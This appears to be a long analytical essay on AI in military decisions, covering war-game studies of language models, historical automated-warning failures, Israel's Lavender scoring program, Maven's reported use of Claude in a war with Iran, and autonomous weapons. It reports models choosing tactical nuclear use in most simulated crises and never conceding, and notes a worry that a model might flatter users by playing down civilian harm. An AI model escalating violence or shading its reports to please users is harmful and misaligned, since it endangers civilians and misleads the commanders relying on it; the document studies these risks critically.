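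Touchent's main finding is that the language of the instructions can change how often a model launches. In the level situation, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs with English instructions and 17% with the same instructions in Japanese. In the winning situation, the rate fell from 40% to zero. In a further test of the winning situation, Touchent kept the instructions in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned a moral harm that was not in the instructions. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

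### Simulated crises

In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crisis games, each played over many turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

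Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but did so in every game with a deadline. Payne likens the model to Jekyll and Hyde. A less dramatic explanation follows from the threshold formula, which values holding back at zero. For a player about to lose, holding back is worth less than zero. If B is 10, L is 5 and C is 1, the threshold is 0.40. If not attacking means a defeat worth −4, the threshold falls to 2/15, or 0.13, so the player has reason to attack even when success is unlikely.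 The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not account for the whole change.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

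GPT-5.2 took part in all three nuclear studies. In Touchent's study it launched in nearly every run, in Payne's it used nuclear weapons in about two-thirds of its games, and in the study by Jensen and colleagues it almost never chose to use them. These figures measure different things, since a game gives a player many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives only one. Even so, they show that a rate from one experiment is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

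Models also gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. An officer who asks once would see only one of those answers. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

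The way a crisis is described can have a similar effect. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play out the dispute over Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. Instructions that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought aggression back to about its usual level.

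In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others. Little of the literature explains how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it. They also object to treating such games as evidence about human leaders, because the purpose of a war game is to study how people decide under pressure. That objection is sound, but a commander who plans to consult a model still needs to know how the model behaves.

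### Models compared with people

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested whether models decide as people do. They gave the same game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models that are now old. The game was a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, in which players set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon.

The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no significant difference for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o. There were only 48 human teams, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence of similarity. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its choices, so the models were poor substitutes for particular people.

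The researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that its accuracy was low. This had no significant effect on the experts or on any of the models. The models Chupilkin tested responded strongly to the odds of winning a war, but a weapon's accuracy is only one of the factors that determine who wins. There may also have been too few human teams to detect a moderate effect.

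In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with groups of MBA students instead of experts. Both received the same briefings and options in four simulated crises. The models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54% of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' 17 to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. The results don't show how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, which would be a fairer standard than chance.

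### From a written scenario to a system in use

These experiments show how changing the stated odds, the country or the wording of a text changes a model's answer. A system in use has different data and instructions, and people may review its output. Anthropic's Claude, for example, has been used within the American targeting system Maven, where it does not play the role of a president choosing between war and peace. Jensen and colleagues therefore advise testing each configured system separately. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of three models' targeting decisions, likewise warns that its results do not predict the behaviour of models adapted for military use.

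Instructions that require a legal review might make a system more cautious than the models in these games, while training it not to refuse military questions might make it less cautious. Human reviewers might catch a bad recommendation, or they might accept it, as most participants did when a robot contradicted them at random.

In the experiments that stated odds of success, the researchers supplied them. The results therefore do not address Renic's objection that machines cannot properly estimate success in war. They also do not show whether a model would notice an unreliable estimate. If operations that a staff rates at 70% succeed only half the time, a model that reads "70%" will treat that figure as accurate unless the text also includes the staff's record.

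## The record of automated and AI-assisted targeting systems

Armed forces relied on automated warnings long before language models existed, and officers often had only minutes to decide whether to believe a warning. Officers who disagreed with the machine were right in some cases and wrong in others.

### The false missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker outside Moscow when an alarm sounded. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the system indicated that the United States had fired five ballistic missiles, and Petrov's orders were to pass such a warning up the chain of command. Tensions were high, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

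Petrov judged the warning to be an error for three reasons, according to Physics Today. He thought a real American attack would begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He also doubted the satellite technology. Finally, the more reliable ground radar, which would have picked up incoming missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing. He was right that the alarm was false, and RallyPoint reports that it was set off when sunlight on high clouds over North Dakota lined up with the satellites' orbits.

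Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was strong. Suppose he had at first thought an attack and a malfunction equally likely. If one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show so few, the odds of an attack fall from 1:1 to 1:50. The computer reported one missile and then four more, but all five reports came from the same satellite system, so the later ones added little. The ground radar was independent evidence. This account relies mostly on Petrov's recollections, and he described his decision as partly a hunch.

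### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board over the Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft by radar and records its operators' actions on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team used the tapes to reconstruct the engagement second by second for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

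The Aegis data were accurate. They showed an aircraft that took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield, and climbed steadily inside a commercial air corridor. Its identification signal matched a normal civilian flight. But early in the flight, a separate console once picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had pointed the console at the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner automatically. The investigators thought it plausible that the code came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and most of the team did not question that identification afterward.

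The crew had other reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Flight 655 did not answer repeated radio warnings. But the crew also had reason to expect an airliner, because Flight 655 was one of ten civilian flights due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, although it took off 27 minutes late. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft.

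Less than half a minute before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the report on without checking the read-out in front of him, which would have shown the climb. He told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large screens Rogers was watching could not display altitude in real time.

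A Navy medical team suggested that stress had led the operator into "scenario fulfillment", in which someone sure of what is happening misperceives data that don't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a simpler cause. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, but the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet. He was told that track 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet. The change of number may not explain everything, because General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the operator's own display would have shown a steady climb. The radar data were correct, but the numbering system made the crew's mistake easier.

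About 18 miles to the east, David Carlson, the captain of the frigate Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. His radar showed a gradual climb, and he detected no emissions typical of an F-14. He did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture. He based this on the system's reputation and had not seen its output.

Senior officers disagreed about the importance of the altitude error. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He also gave little weight to the air corridor and the identification signal, because an attacker could use both as camouflage. But if an attacker and an airliner would give the same signals, those signals are not evidence of an attack either,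 and the crew should have given more weight to how many airliners flew that route.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) recounts. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects, and it had classified both aircraft as attacking missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

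The battery crews had little information with which to correct the software because their links to other radars and headquarters were weak. They had also learned to trust a largely automatic system, which makes sense when many missiles arrive at once and people cannot react in time. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had become less skilled at keeping track of other aircraft because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles.

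The crews knew that most aircraft overhead were friendly. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. The software was wrong and its operators followed it, though the Defense Science Board cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

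The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches a count of two aircraft and nine missiles (2/11). But Patriot batteries shot down only about one in 20,000 flights. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because enemy missiles were rare, as in the earlier base-rate calculation. A buyer who looked only at the risk per flight would have thought the system very safe.

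These cases differ in whether anyone checked the conclusion against independent evidence. Petrov had ground radar to compare with the satellites. The officer on Vincennes had the correct altitude in front of him but relied on a colleague, and the Patriot crews had few ways to check at all. Comparing the cases this way is more useful than generalizing from one of them, because Petrov's alone might suggest that people should overrule machines, and Flight 655 that they should trust them.

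### How Lavender scored people

Lavender is an Israeli program that scores people. Most public information about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to select targets in Gaza. The Israeli military rejects the investigation's main claims.

According to these officers, developers gave the program data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics they shared, then searched for those among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar program and lists possible warning signs, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. As with any classifier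 score, a rating of 80 meant an 80% chance that someone was a militant only if the ratings were calibrated.

People chose the rating at which someone became a potential target. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre said of a similar system that "we rank the results and determine the threshold". A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that when his team ran out of targets for the day, they attacked at a lower threshold because superiors kept demanding more targets. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, it began to mark police officers and civil defence workers too. The magazine does not report which rating served as the cut-off or which commander set it.

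About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand. They found that Lavender had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its wide use. The 90% figure is the share of marked people who were correctly marked, so it already reflects the base rate and is more informative than a detection rate. If it held for all 37,000 marked people, the program had wrongly marked 3,700. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

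The sample says much less about people marked after officers lowered the threshold. Suppose that 20,000 people were above the cut-off when staff drew the sample, and that a lower cut-off later added 17,000 with weaker evidence against them. If 60% of those added were correctly marked, the whole list would look like this:

| Group | People marked | Share correct | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
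| Above the tested cut-off | 20,000 | 90% | 2,000 |
| Added by a lower cut-off | 17,000 | 60% | 6,800 |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 76% | 8,800 |

These figures are invented, but lower thresholds usually have this effect. An officer who still believed the 90% figure would be badly overconfident about anyone in the second group.

What counted as "correct" is also unclear. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample defined "militant" as broadly, they could have counted a police officer as a correct result even though he was a civilian.

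Even when officers had correctly identified a target, they could still bomb the wrong house. They used tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", to learn when a marked person had entered his home. B. said that most mistakes arose because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. At other times the target had left before the bomb fell. If an officer had a 90% chance of being right about the person, then the phone, then the timing, with each chance assuming that the earlier judgments were right, the chance of being right about all three would be about 73%.

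### Twenty-second approvals

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each marked person and approved dozens a day. He checked only whether the voice on the phone was male, because the armed groups had no women members. This check could catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but not a brother or son carrying the target's phone. He said he had "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval.

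The Israeli military told +972 Magazine that AI tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also denied having such a kill list. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted by The Conversation, it described Lavender as simply a database.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two sides' accounts. The military may be describing its rules, while the officers are describing what they do in practice. A person who listens to a voice for 20 seconds has examined the target in a formal sense but has not checked whether the target is a militant.

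The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, mainly because the army wanted to save bombs, yet the army reportedly approved Lavender's wide use only about two weeks into the war. Outsiders cannot compare the six officers' memories with the system's logs. But several officers described the same minimal checks, and some defended them, so their accounts are hard to dismiss as opponents' complaints.

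Officers had little time to review each person partly because commanders decided how much time to allow. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours of work. A hundred officers working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each person and finished in 37 days, although this would have slowed the bombing considerably.

### The thresholds commanders accepted

Some analysts blame commanders' thresholds more than the software. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that a model can give intelligence analysts a likelihood with each identification, and that they should confirm the identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals or informants, unless the likelihood is close to 100%. On this view, a program that correctly showed 60% would not be at fault if a commander treated 60% as enough. B.'s account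 of lowered thresholds supports this reading, though it cannot show how reliable the displayed scores were.

American officials who studied Israel's methods also criticised the process more than its legality. They told the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the American targeting system Maven, that Israel had not broken the law of armed conflict but was "leaning in towards autonomous processes" in a way that the United States was not (GZERO Media, *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm*, 2026). The officials work for a close ally of Israel, so their view of the law is not an independent ruling.

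Commanders also set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, the army at first allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after a week, then rose again because the lower limit rarely let officers attack a house with a whole family inside. To kill some senior commanders, the army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. By comparison, Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and even for bin Laden it would have been 30. The Israeli military says it assesses each attack individually and never attacks when it expects excessive civilian harm.

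The limits on civilian deaths per strike probably mattered more for civilians than Lavender's error rate did. One officer gave the example of a house with one suspected militant and ten civilians. If Lavender is right 90% of the time and the bomb kills everyone, a hundred such strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, including ten people misidentified as militants. With perfect identification, officers would cancel the ten mistaken strikes, but the other 90 would still kill 900 civilians, about 11% fewer. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would have ruled out all hundred strikes.

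Steven Feldstein, a researcher quoted by the NZ Herald, said the Israeli military appeared to have accepted more civilian casualties than before, and he was concerned about combining that change with faster targeting. If a staff finds ten times as many targets and keeps the same civilian casualty limit for each one, it can kill ten times as many civilians without exceeding the limit.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

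In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A commentary in War on the Rocks states that Maven, built by the software company Palantir and running Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write more cautiously in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Claude is "reportedly integrated" into Maven. Hehir (2026) adds in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that American officials have confirmed using AI to assist air strikes in Iran. These works are policy arguments, not records from the system, so they are weak evidence of what Claude contributed to any particular target.

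Rosen and Anderson-Samways use an invented case to explain what such a system could do. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social-media posts to rank possible targets, and shows a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst chooses a target and asks for ways to attack it. When the target prepares to move, the system suggests a strike with a weapon already nearby and flags its larger blast radius. The commander then has to weigh the added risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

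Software in this position could supply estimates for several terms of the threshold formula at once, and an error in one might be hard to notice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways share the ICRC's concern about systems that combine many steps into a single recommendation. They also warn that a model might play down civilian harm because its users want to attack. Models have flattered users in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not claim in their memo that this happened in Iran.

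War on the Rocks notes that such rankings can limit which options a commander sees, and describes a decision that no ranking would settle. An enemy commander responsible for many coalition deaths is in a compound where a strike would be lawful, but he is also in contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. In the threshold formula, the probability of a hit does not measure the harm of losing those talks.

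Critics of the pace of the war often cite a figure of 86 seconds per decision. War on the Rocks derives it from a widely cited rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That is the average time between strikes, not the time anyone spent on each. Fifty teams working in parallel could each have spent 72 minutes on every target they handled, and staff could have checked fixed sites such as air bases months before the war. The figure therefore does not corroborate the 20 seconds that B. reported from his own work.

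The scale of the campaign makes careful review harder. Hehir writes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. At that rate, even a review process that correctly rejects 99% of proposed civilian sites would approve some if enough were proposed.

### The strike on the school in Minab

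During the war, a bombing hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Hehir writes that it killed nearly 200 children and teachers. She does not attribute the figure to a source or say how many of the dead were children, so it is best treated as approximate. She writes that the incident "has been blamed primarily on human error", but does not say who reached that conclusion or what the error was.

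Her account does not establish whether AI had any role in choosing the school. Even if human error contributed, AI could have too. For example, an analyst might fail to correct an old record that listed the building as military, a program might then rank it highly, and a tired officer might approve it. But the building could also have been on a list that people compiled without AI, or someone could have entered the wrong coordinates.

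To decide between such explanations, investigators would need to know when the building entered the target list, which data put it there, what reviewers saw on their screens, and how long they had to review it. Even if AI helped select thousands of other targets, that would not show what happened in this case.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were warning about military AI in general, not presenting a finding about Minab.

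### Why outsiders cannot calculate error rates

Investigators could count the Patriot errors in 2003 because an army soon finds out when it has shot down a friendly aircraft. But two errors in 11 engagements are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Mistaken strikes on the ground are much harder to detect, because the attacker may never visit the site and may record the dead as militants.

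If journalists confirm 20 mistaken strikes in a campaign of 2,000, the error rate is 1% only if they found every mistake. If they found one in 20, there were 400 mistakes and the rate is 20%. Successful strikes are just as hard for outsiders to count, because publishing confirmed hits may reveal how a military found its targets.

Militaries may be unable to compare mistakes in AI-assisted strikes with mistakes in others, because they may not record which strikes used AI. After reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Hehir. Better records are possible. The Aegis tapes preserved the radar data and every button the operators pressed, and without them investigators might have believed the crew's reports of a descending aircraft.

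The known cases are more useful for finding out how mistakes happen. One reused track number is enough to show that a display can mislead a captain, and testers can look for the same fault in other systems. They can also include the phones of known militants' relatives in a test and see whether reviewers notice. This test would have shown that checking for a male voice did not catch the most common error B. described.

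### Hurried approvals and reluctance in experiments

The approvals that B. described look like extreme automation bias, but in the experiments in *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a system than when it came from human analysts. Both accounts can be accurate, because the participants in the experiments judged each proposed strike for themselves, whereas the officers in Gaza said that the army had essentially told them to treat Lavender's output as an order. Even an officer who distrusted the program might therefore have approved its targets.

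Some officers did trust the system, and not simply because it was a machine. They knew about the 90% result, and B. said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He was comparing the system with grieving colleagues, whereas participants in the experiments compared it with analysts working normally.

In the experiments, reluctance was greatest when expected civilian harm was high. In Gaza, commanders had already set how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill, which left officers less reason to consider the question themselves. Officers also faced pressure to keep the bombing going. One told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level.

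These reports are therefore better evidence of how commanders organised the work than of how much people naturally trust machines. Researchers could separate the effects of workload and trust by giving military personnel dozens of cases a day, a quota and a fixed limit on civilian deaths, then telling half of them that AI had compiled the target list and the other half that human analysts had. If both groups approved targets in 20 seconds, the quota and the workload would explain the haste better than trust in AI would.

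## Autonomous weapons: rules and arguments about removing the human decision

An autonomous weapon attacks without waiting for approval, whereas an officer who spends only twenty seconds on a target can still refuse to approve it. The person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A threshold chosen before launch therefore has to apply to every target the weapon encounters.

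### One threshold for many situations

Suppose an officer sends a drone to hunt enemy trucks, and that success has a value of 10 and failure a value of −5, as in the earlier examples. On an empty road, the attack does harm of 1 whether or not it succeeds, so the threshold for the probability of success is 0.40. On a crowded street, the harm is 7 and the threshold is 0.80. The software allows only one cut-off, and the officer expects four out of five encounters to be on empty roads. If the drone's estimates have the same distribution in both places, the best single cut-off uses the average harm of 2.2, which gives (5 + 2.2)/15 = 0.48.

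With that cut-off, the drone will attack a truck on a crowded street at an estimate of 0.50, although the expected value of doing so is −4.5. It will also pass over a truck on an empty road at 0.45, although that attack would be worthwhile. An operator who could see the street would avoid both mistakes. Programmers could give the software two cut-offs and have it estimate how crowded the street is, but that estimate can also be wrong. Or the officer could confine the drone to empty roads, where a cut-off of 0.40 is right.

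The risk also grows the longer the weapon stays active. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military truck, and 50 civilian vehicles pass every hour. The weapon has a 5% chance of attacking at least one of them in the first hour and a 39% chance over ten hours, even though its accuracy stays the same.

People may largely decide who an autonomous weapon kills when they choose where to send it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier, probably the first people to die this way. The drones' maker said that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. If so, civilians' safety depended almost entirely on whether the person who selected the field was right that only enemy soldiers were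 in it.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone towards a petrol station and that its software chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. People had therefore chosen the petrol station, although War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) refers to a weapon "with no human involvement". The drone exploded near its target without reaching it, so the deaths are not evidence that the software misidentified anything.

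### Arkin's ethical governor

Some engineers think software could apply the laws of war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out the best-known design in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He called its central part an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack, and the governor can block it before the weapon fires.

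The governor takes in sensor data about the target and its surroundings, the robot's orders, the available weapons and the military importance of the target. It turns these into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is an identified enemy" or "the target is close to a protected building". It then checks the statements against prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations, which come from the mission. It unlocks the weapon only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires the attack. In a computer simulation modelled on an incident in Afghanistan, the governor stopped a drone from firing at enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery.

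If an attack passes these checks, the governor estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and aim point, then searches for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm as possible. Suppose a large bomb has a 95% chance of destroying a target and would kill eight civilians on average, while a small missile has an 80% chance and would kill one. If the limit for a target of that importance is two expected civilian deaths, the governor chooses the missile. If every option exceeds the limit, it holds fire.

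People must still set the limit for each level of importance, so the governor applies a judgement about proportionality that somebody made beforehand. Noam Lubell, a law professor who gave evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, accepted that software can already estimate civilian harm but said that weighing the harm against military advantage is "something that we cannot imagine a machine doing", according to Army Technology's *Precision weapons and preventing collateral damage*. Arkin's design partly avoids this objection by leaving the weighing to people, but they have to do it in advance for categories of target, and the importance of a particular target can change. A vital bridge, for example, may lose its military importance once the enemy has crossed it.

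The design also assumes that the robot can tell fighters from civilians. Arkin expected sensors and recognition software to become good enough, and his governor applies its rules to whatever information they supply. If the classifier labels a civilian as an enemy, the governor might still block the attack because of a nearby mosque, but it won't protect him as a civilian. Where fighters are rare, most of the people a classifier flags may be civilians, and the governor could permit attacks on them while applying every rule correctly. The rules also need a classifier score such as 0.9 to be converted to "true" or "false", so whoever sets the cut-off decides how uncertain an identification can be and still count as true.

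Arkin added a component that compares the harm observed after a strike with the harm predicted. If the harm was worse than predicted, a variable he called guilt rises, and at set levels the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons. This would limit repeated mistakes only if the robot can detect them, and a robot that has mistaken a civilian for a fighter may record his death as a success.

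Arkin's standard was that robots should do better than soldiers, not that they should be perfect, and he expected them to work alongside soldiers on narrow tasks. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has come to support the idea. In 2014 he chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians or judge proportionality. Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, which relays the Guardian, reports that he now thinks AI can already assess whether a target is legitimate and whether civilians would die. He would have a person supervise the system without approving each attack. Neither Omand's change of mind nor Arkin's simulation shows how often such a weapon would be wrong in actual use.

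### Speed and jamming

Russian jamming is one reason drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). When jamming cuts the link, an operator cannot approve a strike, so the drone either makes the decision itself or does not attack. Supporters of letting the drone decide can fairly argue that comparing it with a careful human operator is irrelevant, because no operator is available.

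Sometimes it is better for a drone that loses its link not to attack. It can turn back or come down in an empty field, and its owners lose a cheap machine and one opportunity. Jamming can also mislead the drone. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone mistakenly hit an oil facility in Latvia, and TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* gives as one possible explanation that Russian electronic interference disrupted its autonomous system. The case for letting a jammed drone attack without a human decision is therefore strongest for a short final approach to a military vehicle on a front line that civilians have left.

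Jamming also weakens a popular compromise, in which the weapon selects targets and fires unless a person watching it objects. If jamming cuts the link, the person cannot object and the attack goes ahead, whereas a weapon that needs approval to fire would hold fire. Human supervision would then fail under the same jamming that armies give as a reason for autonomy.

Even with a working link, a supervisor may have little time to review each attack. Someone watching 20 drones that each propose an attack every ten minutes has an average of 30 seconds per proposal. A brief loss of control can also do harm. Hehir describes a US Navy test in which operators lost control of a drone for three minutes and it caused a tugboat to capsize.

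The argument from speed is strong for incoming missiles, because a crew that waits for a considered decision may be killed. Even then, the Patriot shootdowns show the danger of relying on a fast classification. The argument is weaker for attacks on people, where commanders often set the pace. A British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor. That may be true, but copying them helps only if the weapons hit the enemy more often than they hit friendly troops or civilians.

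### Consistency, fear and revenge

Software does not tire, so it applies the same rule all night, but it also repeats the same mistake. If a thousand soldiers each have a 5% chance of misjudging a particular scene, about 50 will get it wrong, whereas a thousand drones running a program that always misjudges it will all get it wrong. Programmers can correct every drone at once, but only after someone finds the error, and the enemy may find it first. US senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents deliberately.

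Arkin's main moral argument was that robots would not panic or take revenge. He cited a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He also pointed out that a robot need not shoot to protect itself. A soldier who holds fire may die, which lowers his threshold for firing, just as approaching defeat does for a player in a crisis game. A robot whose loss hardly matters can keep a higher threshold and wait for better evidence.

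A remote operator has much the same advantage, because she is not in danger either. The advantage therefore supports sending a machine more clearly than it supports removing the human decision.

Soldiers also hold back when they could lawfully kill. In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed recalls flying a small drone with a grenade dropper in Ukraine in 2022. He wanted his first confirmed kill and asked to attack a Russian observation post. His commander refused, because the Russians would take revenge and nobody needed to die. A weapon programmed to attack observation posts would probably have attacked this one, and better recognition software would not have prevented the attack. An officer could have forbidden attacks in that sector, but only if he had thought of the problem before the launch.

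Reed also describes reports that men in a unit he served with had shot bound prisoners, and he does not claim that people are reliably merciful. Roth, in *AI weapons systems are already here*, describes restraint on a larger scale. In 2011 the Egyptian army refused to fire on protesters in Cairo, and President Hosni Mubarak fell. Roth argues that autonomous weapons would not have refused and might have kept him in power.

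Removing emotion from the decision prevents some murders and some acts of mercy. Nobody knows which are more common, because investigators look for unlawful killings and armies have little reason to record lawful killings that soldiers chose not to carry out.

### A firefight in Afghanistan

Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that people should keep the decision to fire, drawing on his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, using high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices. He trusted his men and let them fire.

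They fired at the wrong place. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos relied on several sources that agreed but were not fully independent. The intercepts made it likely that fighters were somewhere nearby, but he would have heard the same messages whether the figures on the ridge were enemies or Americans. The snipers and gunners were all expecting an attack, so one group's report may have influenced what the other saw. Ramos grants that a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His story is therefore a better argument for decision support than for unaided human judgement, which he acknowledges in his title.

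He still thinks machines cannot replace people in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier infers which from behaviour and context. In his view, software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less they could misidentify.

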